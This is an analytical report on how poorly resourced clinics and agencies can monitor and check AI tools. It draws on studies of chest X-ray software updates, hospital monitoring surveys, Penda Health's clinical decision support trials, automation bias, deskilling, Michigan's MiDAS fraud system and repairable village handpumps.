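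A new version of the software can undo this work. In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) ran two versions on X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, all of whom had laboratory results. The new version gave nearly everyone a higher score, and the median rose from 0.35 to 0.61. At the old cut-off, the new version caught 96.4% of cases, up from 90.4%, but correctly left only 23.1% of healthy people unflagged, down from 45.8%. Keeping that cut-off would have required 36% more laboratory tests. With a new cut-off, the new version performed about as well as the old one.

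A laboratory would notice a third more samples. It would be less likely to complain if an update lowered the scores, because it would have less work. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* (Qin, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) found lower scores after an update to another product. To catch 90% of cases, version 6 needed a cut-off of 62 and version 7 needed 50. A programme that kept the cut-off at 62 after the update would have caught slightly fewer than 88%. This loss is small, and the new version was more accurate overall, but only a programme with confirmed outcomes could have detected the loss.

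Codlin and colleagues write that suppliers sell new versions under the same name with little guidance on what has changed, and that so far only the tuberculosis programmes' own investigations have revealed changes that affect accuracy. For places with few resources, Chen and colleagues suggest four minimum measures: a log of software versions, a count of referrals, occasional weighted testing of unflagged people, and agreed triggers for calling in help. Nobody has yet tested these measures together.

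### Who monitors

The best figures on how many institutions check their AI come from the United States. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, about 65% of which used predictive models. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, reports that 61% of the hospitals using models had checked one for accuracy and 44% had checked for bias. According to Healthcare Dive, these percentages cover only checks on a hospital's own data, and hospitals with high profit margins or models they had built themselves were more likely to have done them.

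The 2024 survey was the first to ask about monitoring after installation. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal brief, reports that 79% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after installation, and 58% did so for all or most of them. The 58.1% given earlier as the share of hospitals doing any monitoring is probably the share that monitored all or most of their models. Another 18% answered "don't know", although the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's IT.

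An appendix to the brief breaks down the monitoring figures by type of hospital. Chang and colleagues do not label these figures further, but the figures fit the 58% average, so they appear to refer to all or most models. Critical access hospitals are small hospitals in remote areas.

| Hospitals compared | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, and part of a hospital system | 38% | 62% |
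| Critical access, and all others | 47% | 61% |
| Rural, and urban | 51% | 62% |
| Under 100 beds, and 400 beds or more | 53% | 65% |

The widest gap is between independent hospitals and those in a hospital system, which suggests that access to a larger organisation's staff may matter more than a hospital's size. Differences in the hospitals' wealth or in the products they use could also explain the gap.

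These figures probably overstate how much useful monitoring hospitals do. Hospitals reported on themselves, and only 51% of those invited replied. The question covered any "evaluation or monitoring", so a single check in the first month would count. The survey didn't cover how many cases a hospital had checked or whether it had confirmed their outcomes. A hospital that reviewed 20 true cases would have little chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, yet it could truthfully say that it monitors its models. Suppliers often have no plan for monitoring after release either. A review cited by Dolin and colleagues found that only 9% of AI health products registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included one.

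### A programme that did follow up

Google's eye-screening AI in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu is a rare example of a system that was checked over the long term in places with few specialists. Aravind Eye Hospitals used it to screen about 600,000 people with diabetes for retinal damage. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes how the partners checked it. About once a quarter, they drew roughly 400 images at random from all the sites using the system. Three graders from a pool of 20 US-certified eye doctors examined each image. Because the sample was random, it included patients the AI had passed as healthy, so the graders could find cases it had missed.

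The published analysis covers 4,537 patients at 45 Aravind sites between January 2019 and July 2023, 38% of them from rural sites. The graders found 146 patients with severe damage. Among images clear enough to grade, the AI's sensitivity for severe damage was 97.0% (margin of error 92.6% to 99.2%). It rated four severe cases as moderate, but moderate cases also get a referral, so every patient with severe damage in the sample was referred. Among all patients whose sight was at risk, including those with swelling at the centre of the retina, it failed to refer 3.7%.

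This is good evidence that an AI system can work well in such places for years. Three graders read each of the 4,537 images, for a total of at least 13,600 readings, and Brant and colleagues call the process costly. Even so, a typical quarter's sample contained only about eight severe cases, so the partners would have needed more than a year of samples to reliably detect a fall from 97% to 87%. The 97.0% is an average over four and a half years, so it could hide a temporary decline.

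Google and its sister company Verily took part in the study, and many of the researchers worked for Google. The result does not carry over to other products. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested several eye-screening systems for use in Indian public health care and found sensitivities from 59.7% to 97.7%.

### Why published declines are a poor guide to where AI declines

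Brant and colleagues believe theirs was the first large study of how an approved eye-screening AI performed after release. Like most published reports of decline, it came from organisations with the specialists, records and money to check an AI's performance.

Counting reported declines can make the weakest institutions look safer than they are. Suppose an AI tool's performance declines at 10 of 100 well-staffed hospitals and 40 of 100 small clinics. If the hospitals notice and report 80% of the declines and the clinics 5%, there will be eight reports from hospitals and two from clinics. Someone who counted the reports would conclude that decline was four times as common at the hospitals, when it was four times as common at the clinics.

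The numbers are invented, and no study has measured the real ones. Published cases may also exaggerate how common decline is, since a hospital whose model stays accurate has less reason to write about it. Suppliers, however, have an incentive to publish good results and not poor ones. A clinic that has never reported a problem with its AI may have a tool that works, or may have checked too few cases to know.

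## Whether the people using the system can catch its errors

An institution that cannot gather enough confirmed outcomes to monitor an AI system usually relies on its staff to catch mistakes one at a time. The system makes a suggestion, and a nurse, teacher or caseworker decides whether to act on it. This arrangement, often called a "human in the loop", is probably the most common safeguard for AI, and some laws require it for certain uses.

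Human review works as a safeguard only if the reviewer knows enough to recognise a wrong answer, has enough time to look for one, and has the authority to overrule it. The reviewer also needs some information that the system did not use. A nurse who receives a tuberculosis score based on an X-ray can ask the patient about coughing and weight loss, which the X-ray does not show. But if a tool uses only the nurse's notes, a symptom she forgot to ask about will be missing from both her judgement and the tool's output.

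A reviewer can also do harm by overruling correct answers. Suppose a tool that answers yes or no is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. If the reviewer overturns half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, she corrects 50 errors and adds 90, which leaves 140. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

where e is the share of the tool's answers that are wrong, c is the share of wrong answers the reviewer overturns, and f is the share of right answers she overturns. For a tool that is wrong 10% of the time, c has to be more than nine times f. For one that is wrong 2% of the time, it has to be 49 times f, so a more accurate tool needs a more discerning reviewer. The formula counts all errors equally. A clinic might reasonably accept some extra sputum tests to avoid one missed case of tuberculosis.

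### The Penda clinics in Kenya

Some of the best evidence on how health workers use AI advice comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. As the officer fills in the patient's record, Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The tool shows a green mark if the model finds no problem. If the model finds a moderate problem, the tool shows a yellow mark, which the officer can choose to open. A red alert pops up for a serious problem, and the officer has to acknowledge it before continuing but can still ignore the advice.

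When an AI tool checks a clinical officer's work, the officer still has to judge whether the AI is right. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which this worked well. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert flagged the boy's raised heart rate, and Njeri listened to his chest and heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The stethoscope let Njeri test the alert without relying on the AI.

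*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits in 15 Penda clinics. Penda had randomly given about half of its clinicians access to the tool. Doctors who did not know which visits had involved AI rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its staff helped to write it.

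These gains depended on a lot of support. In the first month, when clinicians had the tool and some training but nobody was following up, the reductions were only 6% and 4%, small enough to be due to chance. The software ran silently for clinicians without access, so Penda could count the alerts they would have seen. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so displaying the alerts was making almost no difference.

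Penda then appointed a respected clinician at each site to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually, and showed each one how their rate of unresolved alerts ranked against their colleagues'. Its engineers had also cut the tool's average response time to under three seconds. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others. The clinicians who had ignored the most alerts began ignoring more of them again towards the end.

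During the first month, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen. The alerts did not always appear on the screen then, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen them.

A randomised trial then ran at all 16 clinics from April to July 2025, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues counted treatment as having failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the AI and 2.0% of the others.

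After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure with the AI were 0.77 times those without it (margin of error 0.55 to 1.08). This reverses the raw percentages, which slightly favour the officers without AI, because the two groups drew patients from the clinics in different proportions. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's. The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it is compatible with no effect.

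The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

### What clinicians did with the alerts

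In the trial, a panel of Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised a red alert. The panel rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's decision justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716.

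Most of the 716 unjustified decisions came from making too little use of good advice. The advice fell short of safe and appropriate in only 82 cases, and the officer followed it fully in only 195. Even if all those decisions were unjustified, they would account for at most 277 of the 716. In at least 439 of the unjustified decisions (61%), the officer therefore disregarded some or all of a good recommendation.

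The low rate of full compliance may reflect how the trial was run. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives or enforcement because they wanted to test the tool under routine conditions. The panel may also have been too harsh, since it judged from records and an officer may have had a reason they didn't write down. Doctors also disagree about such judgements. When two doctors rated the same visit in the 2025 study, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair.

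The trial reveals little about whether officers can spot bad advice, because the panel found only 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), a review of an earlier version of the tool, is more useful here. Doctors examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 consultations. Of those recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared in the final notes, even though officers had changed their notes in only 38% of all consultations. Officers ignored much of the AI's advice, but this did not reliably keep harmful recommendations out of the notes.

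The tool may still have done more good than harm. In 118 consultations, the officer's first version contained a risk that was completely gone from the final notes.

Penda's own quality team had missed this problem when it audited 100 randomly chosen cases early in the same version's use and found no harmful advice. If 7.8% of cases contained harmful advice, as the later review found, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 100 would be less than one in a thousand. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards, or the tool or its use changed between the audits. Even an institution with a quality team can therefore find no harmful advice where other reviewers would find some.

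The Nigerian study described earlier directly measured whether health workers could tell good advice from bad. Its 21 health workers in Kano had three-year diplomas, and the language model gave them almost four recommendations per patient. The researchers used a second model to classify whether each recommendation would move the health worker's plan closer to that of the physician who examined the same patient. It classified about 53% as moving the plan closer, 35% as moving it further away, and the rest as unclear. The table gives the share that health workers followed, calculated from the study's averages.

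| Recommendations on | Followed if it moved the plan closer to the physician's | Followed if it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| All subjects, including the patient's history | 37% | 34% |

The health workers were fairly good at rejecting poor suggestions about what to tell patients, which is central to their training. With laboratory tests, they did hardly better than chance. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, and the health workers' decisions did not affect the patients' treatment, so they may have taken less care than usual. However, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* reports that the researchers had told them to expect flawed advice and to adopt only what they agreed with.

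Part of the difficulty was that the model and the health worker relied on the same notes, so a health worker who had overlooked a symptom could not catch the model's resulting error. When the researchers instead gave the model the physician's description of the symptoms, its suggestions for laboratory tests moved closer to the physician's choices.

Users also rarely report the errors they do notice. The health workers reported an AI error in 0.5% of consultations, but 56% of them said at the end of the study that the model sometimes made errors. Reporting an error meant writing an explanation, which may have put them off.

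### How Penda differs from the weakest clinics

Penda had used electronic records since 2017 and introduced its first automated reminders, based on fixed decision trees, in 2019. Its clinical leaders could view the input and output of more than 8,000 calls to the AI model each day. It also had an IT team, a clinical quality team, regular training and an established system for reporting harm to patients. OpenAI credits Penda with a "uniquely strong focus on quality of care". A rural health post with one nurse has no clinical leaders, IT team or clinical quality team.

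This difference could affect the results in either direction. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that Penda's high standards left the AI less to improve, so a weaker clinic might benefit more. But a weaker clinic would also have nobody to notice that staff were ignoring alerts. The first month of the 2025 study may be a better guide to such a clinic than the later results, although Penda's technical staff were already fixing software problems then.

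Time is likely to be short in both places. Njeri told Michigan Public that the team may see five or six patients an hour, and that the AI's suggestions were helpful about half the time and rarely wrong. In the 2025 study, a typical consultation took 16 minutes with the tool and 13 without it, and a nurse with a full waiting room would find it hard to spare three more minutes per patient. In the later trial, a typical consultation took 11 minutes in both groups.

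### Over-reliance

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, define automation bias as clinicians deferring to an AI suggestion even when it is wrong. Psychologists studied the effect in cockpits long before it became a concern in clinics. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and all had gauges that were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it noticed 59% of such events, while students with only the gauges noticed 97%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

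Experts catch more of a system's errors than novices do, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions presented as coming from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. All of the radiologists could read a mammogram without help, which a clinic nurse could not do.

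Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed written cases with a language model's help. Those given some deliberately wrong suggestions scored 73%, compared with 85% for those given suggestions without errors.

These experiments contain more errors than most real tools make, so they may exaggerate the total harm. They may also understate how hard it is to catch a rare error, since a user who has seen hundreds of correct answers has little reason to check the next one. Doctors in experiments accept too much, while Penda's officers ignored too much. The same busy person could easily make both mistakes, because accepting a ready-made diagnosis saves time, while responding to an alert that requires another examination takes time.

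### Loss of skill

People who use an AI tool for months may also get worse at the task it helps with. That would make them worse at catching its errors and leave the institution less able to do the work if it had to switch the tool off. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four colonoscopy centres in Poland. The centres had introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, and the researchers examined only colonoscopies done without it.

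The measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, this share fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The margin of error on the six-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points. The 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*.

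The study compared two periods, so something other than the AI may have changed between them. The centres randomly assigned patients to a colonoscopy with or without AI only after the AI arrived, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, and the doctors may instead have been paying less attention when the AI was off.

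In the published exchange that followed, van de Sande and colleagues argued that doctors might be shifting their attention to other parts of the job, and that this is harmful only if the institution fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommended measuring performance separately with and without AI and scheduling regular work with the AI off. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field needed trials to establish whether the effect was real.

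A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but the first and last were about the same in an analysis that allowed for differences between individual doctors.

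This result weakens the case for lasting loss of skill but does not rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. They note that they measured performance after doctors had stopped, while the Polish study measured it when doctors were still using AI in other procedures.

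If they are right, the risk is greatest in a clinic where the tool is sometimes unavailable. A nurse who uses it four days a week and loses it on the fifth to a power cut is in much the same position as the Polish doctors.

Both studies concern specialists who already had the skill. Many users in weak institutions never had it, and a well-designed tool might train them. In the 2025 Penda study, the share of visits in which the AI's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, while it stayed at 45–50% among those who did not. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning. It could also mean that clinicians learned to write notes the model would accept, although doctors' independent ratings of the notes improved too.

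### Michigan's unemployment agency

In October 2013 the US state of Michigan began using a computer system called MiDAS to detect fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits. MiDAS followed fixed rules that people had written and did not learn from data, so it is no guide to the kinds of mistakes a learned model makes. But it is good evidence about how an office reviews and corrects automated decisions.

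MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers' reports. If the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the claimant no longer checked. Someone who did not answer within ten days could automatically receive a finding of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds. Around the time it adopted the system, the agency laid off about a third of its staff, some 400 people.

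The agency's first review covered 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and 93% of them were wrong. Its full review, finished in 2017, covered about 62,800 findings. It overturned 85% of those the computer had made alone and 44% of those in which an employee had taken some part. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure how much the employees helped. But involving employees was not enough to make the findings reliable.

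The agency let the system decide cases alone for 22 months, until August 2015. It took two more years to complete the review, and the state did not agree to a $20 million settlement with people it had wrongly accused until 2022. Claimants noticed the errors as soon as the state took their wages. They could appeal or sue, but they could not stop the system, and the agency had fewer staff left to handle their complaints.

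### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

Requiring a person to approve every decision, an obvious response to Michigan's failure, can make matters worse, according to Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. His argument begins with evidence that people generally cannot do what these policies require: they defer to bad advice, override good advice, and seldom improve an algorithm's decisions reliably.

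A requirement for human review therefore gives little protection in practice, but it makes officials and the public more willing to accept an algorithm they might otherwise have rejected. It also lets the agency and the supplier blame a wrong decision on the caseworker who approved it, or on the nurse in a clinic, even if that person had only two minutes and no way to check it.

The loss of effort that the Polish study may have detected would make this worse. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre noted that people often expect humans to oversee AI decisions, which is a problem if the AI leads those humans to put less effort into their own decisions.

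The best reply is that Green's evidence mostly concerns people who review algorithms without much help, and that people can get better at reviewing. Within weeks, Penda roughly halved the share of visits with unresolved red alerts by coaching its clinicians and measuring what they did. Human review can also be useful without being reliable. A nurse who knows that a patient is pregnant may stop a dangerous prescription even if the nurse misses many other errors. A clinic without a doctor has to compare the tool with the care it would otherwise give, which may be poor. Withholding a useful tool until someone has proved that the nurse can supervise it could also lead to deaths.

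Green would keep people in decisions, but asks agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their planned form of human oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the system. This answers much of the reply, because Penda could show such evidence. Its improvement came from an organisation that measured how staff responded to the AI and had people to act on the results. Where nobody does this, there is little reason to expect the nurse's review to be better than the reviews studied in Kano and Nairobi.

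An institution could test its staff on stored cases with known answers, including some wrong suggestions and counting how many of them the staff reject. With 50 planted errors, a catch rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to distinguish a useful check from one that exists only on paper. The test would also need correct suggestions, since a nurse who rejected everything would catch every error. A clinic with one nurse would need someone from outside to prepare the cases.

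## Choosing technology that its users can repair

A clinic that cannot supervise a complicated AI tool may be better off with a simpler one that its staff can check and fix. From the 1960s, some economists and engineers made the same argument about machinery for poor countries, calling for "appropriate technology" that suits its users' skills, money and materials. Villages across Africa have since received a handpump designed for local repair, and its record shows how far good design can make up for a weak institution.

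### Schumacher's argument and the village pump

In *Small is Beautiful* (1973), the economist E. F. Schumacher compared technologies by the cost of the equipment behind each job. In symbolic figures, a poor country's traditional tools cost $1 per job and a rich country's machinery $1,000, and Schumacher wanted something in between, at about $100. One reason was how long workers would have to save for their own equipment. A worker who saves one month's pay a year needs 12 years to buy equipment that costs a year's earnings, and 120 years if it costs ten years' earnings.

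Schumacher cared most about creating jobs, but he also expected simple equipment to be easier to understand and "suitable for maintenance and repair on the spot". He thought equipment far beyond people's means could do harm, because they might give up and stop doing even what they had managed before.

The United Nations and World Bank handpump project of the 1980s applied similar thinking to water. *VLOM for Rural Water Supply* (Colin, 1999), a review of the project's results, describes the problem it responded to. Villages in India had a sturdy pump, the India Mark II, but relied on government teams for difficult repairs below ground. Each team looked after 500 pumps, and average downtime rose to 45 days as more pumps were installed. The project therefore set a standard called village-level operation and maintenance, or VLOM. To meet it, a pump had to be reliable in the field, cost-effective,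 and simple enough for a village caretaker to maintain with minimal skills and a few tools. It also had to be made in the country, mainly so that spare parts would be available.

The best-known pump of this kind is the Afridev, which went into limited production in Kenya in 1985. The Christian Science Monitor's 1986 report *Simple pump makes big splash in Africa* says that it cost $300 and that three villagers with a little training could take it apart, service it and reassemble it in under an hour with a single wrench. New bearings cost 30 cents to make and a set of spares about $10. The developers gave the design away so that anyone could manufacture it.

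Loughborough University's *VLOM pumps* explains what makes such quick repairs possible. To replace a worn seal at the bottom of an older deep-well pump, a crew has to haul up the whole pipe, section by section. In the newer design, the pipe is at least as wide as the pumping cylinder, so villagers can pull the piston up through it and leave the pipe in place.

### Why repairable pumps still failed

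By the early 1990s, pumps throughout the developing world, including some of the new designs, had fallen into disrepair. Some repairs were still too hard for villagers. Colin reports that a village caretaker could not repair even an Afridev when its main pipe cracked, and that in Ethiopia the clip-on joints between its rods came apart after a few months, so someone had to fish out the fallen rods with a special tool. In one part of Guinea-Bissau, the WAVIN, another pump that villagers were supposed to be able to repair, broke so often that people stopped fixing it even when the parts were free.

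Shops also have little reason to stock cheap parts. A district with 100 Afridevs, each needing one $10 set a year, would spend only $1,000 a year on them. In the Karonga district of Malawi, village shops stopped selling spares for lack of business, although wholesalers in the towns still had them.

The parts on sale may be of poor quality. Ask for Water cites checks in Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Malawi and Uganda that found 32% to 90% of sampled components did not meet the specifications. These samples can't show how common the problem is, but buyers are poorly equipped to detect it. Of 33 organisations that bought pumps directly, a third had no procedure for checking them. Since the designs are public, dozens of factories can make the pumps, and no organisation formally oversees the international specifications, which have hardly changed since 2007 or 2008. Even sound parts may not last. RWSN's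 *Stop the rot* reports evidence of groundwater that rapidly corrodes pipes and rods in at least 20 African countries.

*Barriers to handpump serviceability in Malawi* (Truslove, Coulson and colleagues, 2020) analysed 21,997 Afridev handpumps up to 15 years old. Where households paid a monthly fee, 88% of one-year-old pumps and 68% of 15-year-old pumps worked as designed. Where they paid nothing, the shares were 83% and 43%. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of worn or broken parts were 17–42% lower at sites that kept spares, and roughly three to four times higher where the water was of poor quality or ran short in some seasons. Each pump was surveyed only once, so the figures cannot establish causation, and a well-organised village may both keep spares and treat its pump better. But the borehole seems to matter more than the spares, and users cannot fix a bad borehole by repairing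 the pump.

Volunteers were supposed to do the repairs. *Is community management an efficient and effective model of public service delivery?* (Chowns 2015) surveyed 679 water points in four districts of Malawi. A committee of six to ten villagers typically got a week's training and then permanent responsibility for the pump. Chowns found that the committees rarely did maintenance and saved on average 2% of the expected amount, and that repairs were slow and poor. Paying mechanics by the job did not always solve the problem. In Guinea-Bissau, mechanics who charged villages for repairs earned so little that after four years they could not replace their bicycles.

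Some projects did much better. In Karonga, a project team spent four years preparing villages to look after their Afridevs. Two years after all support had ended, 95% of the pumps worked, and villagers were replacing rods and even sections of pipe. But they did no preventive maintenance, and in most cases at least one of the four essential tools was missing. In Inhambane, Mozambique, where the aid organisation CARE trained village repair groups, 97% of 135 Afridevs worked and the average downtime was under ten days. Villagers did at least part of the repair in 77% of breakdowns.

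A project in Guinea-Bissau got 90% of its pumps working, although three-quarters of them were not designed for village repair. Colin infers that the maintenance system may matter at least as much as the pump. Colin also found that supporting village repair was not easier for governments than running their own repair teams, though they had hoped it would be. Training villagers took years, and it was the job of the same underfunded departments that had failed to fix the pumps.

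### The Bush Pump and the PlayPump

Two pumps in southern Africa took nearly opposite approaches to repair. The Zimbabwe Bush Pump dates from 1933, and the country had about 30,000 installations of the current version by 2010, according to Press Portal's *Fluid or Frozen Zimbabwe Bush Pump and the PlayPump*, an article by Ralph Borland. The hardware cost about $1,200. All its components come from Zimbabwean manufacturers, so spares are available, as Morgan (1995) reports. The handle turns on a block of hardwood that lasts one or two decades and "still operates when old and badly worn", in the words of Morgan (1989), in *The Zimbabwe Bush Pump*. (Morgan led the redesign, so this is not a neutral opinion.)

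Mol and de Laet (2000) made the pump famous among scholars of technology with *The Zimbabwe Bush Pump*. They call it "fluid" and argue that in remote places an adaptable object may prove stronger than a rigid one. In practice, according to Borland, the pump can keep working in disrepair, villages help decide where it goes and how to run it, and its designers kept changing it after watching how people used it.

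Villagers cannot maintain the pump alone, however, and state-funded crews handle the heavier repairs. Akvopedia's *Bush pump* adds that installation takes well-trained mechanics, that maintenance involves lifting tackle, and that the pump corrodes in acidic water.

The PlayPump is a children's roundabout that pumps water into a raised tank as it turns. Advertisements on the tank were meant to pay for maintenance. In 2006, American donors announced $16.4 million to install more of them, at about $14,000 each. The charity WaterAid later pointed out that the price of one PlayPump would buy four conventional handpumps.

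UNICEF's *An Evaluation of the PlayPump Water System as an Appropriate Technology* (2007) found the machine robust and less prone to breakdown than ordinary handpumps. The weakness was in the repair arrangements. Users could not open the pump, and had to phone or text a company in South Africa, which then contacted a local team. In Mozambique, about 60% of the communities visited said that the mechanics came promptly. In Zambia, users at 63% of sites didn't know whom to contact, a quarter of the pumps needed some repair, and one school had waited five months for someone to fix a tap. Three-quarters of the Zambian pumps carried no advertisements. (All of the Zambian percentages would fit a sample of only eight pumps.)

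PlayPumps usually replaced the handpump on an existing borehole, so users lost their fallback. Users at 63% of the Zambian sites preferred the old pump. By 2010 even the PlayPump's strongest backers accepted that the planned roll-out was unrealistic, according to *The PlayPump* (2010) from Columbia's Earth Institute.

The contrast supports the case for repairable design, but less strongly than it first appears, because the pumps differed in other ways. Filling the PlayPump's tank took about four hours of continuous pumping, and adults had to push the roundabout when no children were around. The Bush Pump had the support of a government that encouraged aid organisations to use one national model. With better support, the PlayPump might have stayed in repair but still been a poor way to raise water.

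### Critics of "appropriate" technology

Schumacher's own term was "intermediate technology". Participants at a 1968 conference in Oxford proposed "appropriate" instead, partly because "intermediate" sounded second-rate, according to Akubue's *Appropriate Technology for Socioeconomic Development in Third World Countries*. Even after the name changed, critics called the approach inefficient, and some saw it as a way for rich countries to stay ahead by keeping the best machines for themselves.

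Akubue replies that an inferior tool would not be appropriate, because "appropriate" means the best available for the circumstances. That is true, but it only helps if somebody compares the options and lets the users choose. An agency that offers a village one pump can call it appropriate without comparing it to others or giving the villagers a choice. Akubue's better reply is that countries can start with simple technology and move on to more complex kinds, so accepting a simple tool now need not mean keeping it forever.

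Another objection is that simple design gave governments and donors an excuse to leave. Chowns argues that village management failed technically and financially but still "worked" for the state and donors, because it relieved them of responsibility for a public service. RWSN's *Still barking up the wrong tree?* calls it a "fig-leaf for state and donor failure". Central repair services had already failed in many places, so villages often did not lose a working service. But the villagers who took over repairs were among the people least able to pay for them, and this arrangement looked reasonable because the repairs were supposed to be easy.

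The same could happen with AI. If a ministry gives a nurse a tool with a simple settings page and a manual, the ministry can later say that she was responsible for maintaining it, even if she never had the time or the data to check its accuracy.

### Broken equipment in hospitals

Hospital equipment resembles medical AI more than a pump does, and donors supply much of it. *Effectiveness of medical equipment donations to improve health systems* (Perry and Malkin, 2011) found that 42,925 of 112,040 items, or 38.3%, were out of service in hospital inventories from 16 countries. The main causes were lack of training, poor equipment management and weak infrastructure. The share is lower than people often claim when they say that most medical equipment in poor countries is broken, with estimates of up to 96%.

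The inventories covered hospital equipment in general, not only donated items, and they may be inaccurate. A doctor who worked in West Africa and Nicaragua writes in WGBH's *Rage Against the Busted Medical Machines* (2016) that most hospitals there had no up-to-date inventory. The same article puts the share of equipment out of service in high-income countries at under 1%, so even a large error in the inventories would leave a wide gap between the two rates.

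Many of the repairs are simple. *Evidence-based approach to the maintenance of laboratory and medical equipment* (Malkin and Keane, 2010) reports that engineers and engineering students tried to fix 2,529 broken devices in 60 poorly resourced hospitals, using only locally available materials. They got 1,821 (72%) working again. About a quarter of the repairs with good enough records consisted of installing the device properly or showing staff how to use it. Most of the others involved basic electrical, mechanical, plumbing or power-supply work.

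Malkin and Keane then listed the skills used in the repairs and found that 107 basic skills were enough to fix 66% of all the broken devices, or about nine in ten of those that were repaired. They proposed training technician's assistants in just those skills. The 66% is a projection, since the people who made the repairs had more training than such an assistant would. A device that works on the day of repair may also break again. But the result is good evidence that a hospital can fix much of its equipment without a specialist or imported parts.

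Cost is a harder problem. *Medical imaging in the global public health* (Malkin and Teninty, 2014) reports that nearly half of all donated X-ray equipment is out of service, and that maintenance and repair usually cost more than the machine, so a donation may not save the hospital money. Free AI software has the same drawback, because a clinic that uses it to screen for tuberculosis would still have to pay for the thousands of sputum tests needed to detect a decline in the software's accuracy.

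### What a repairable AI system would look like

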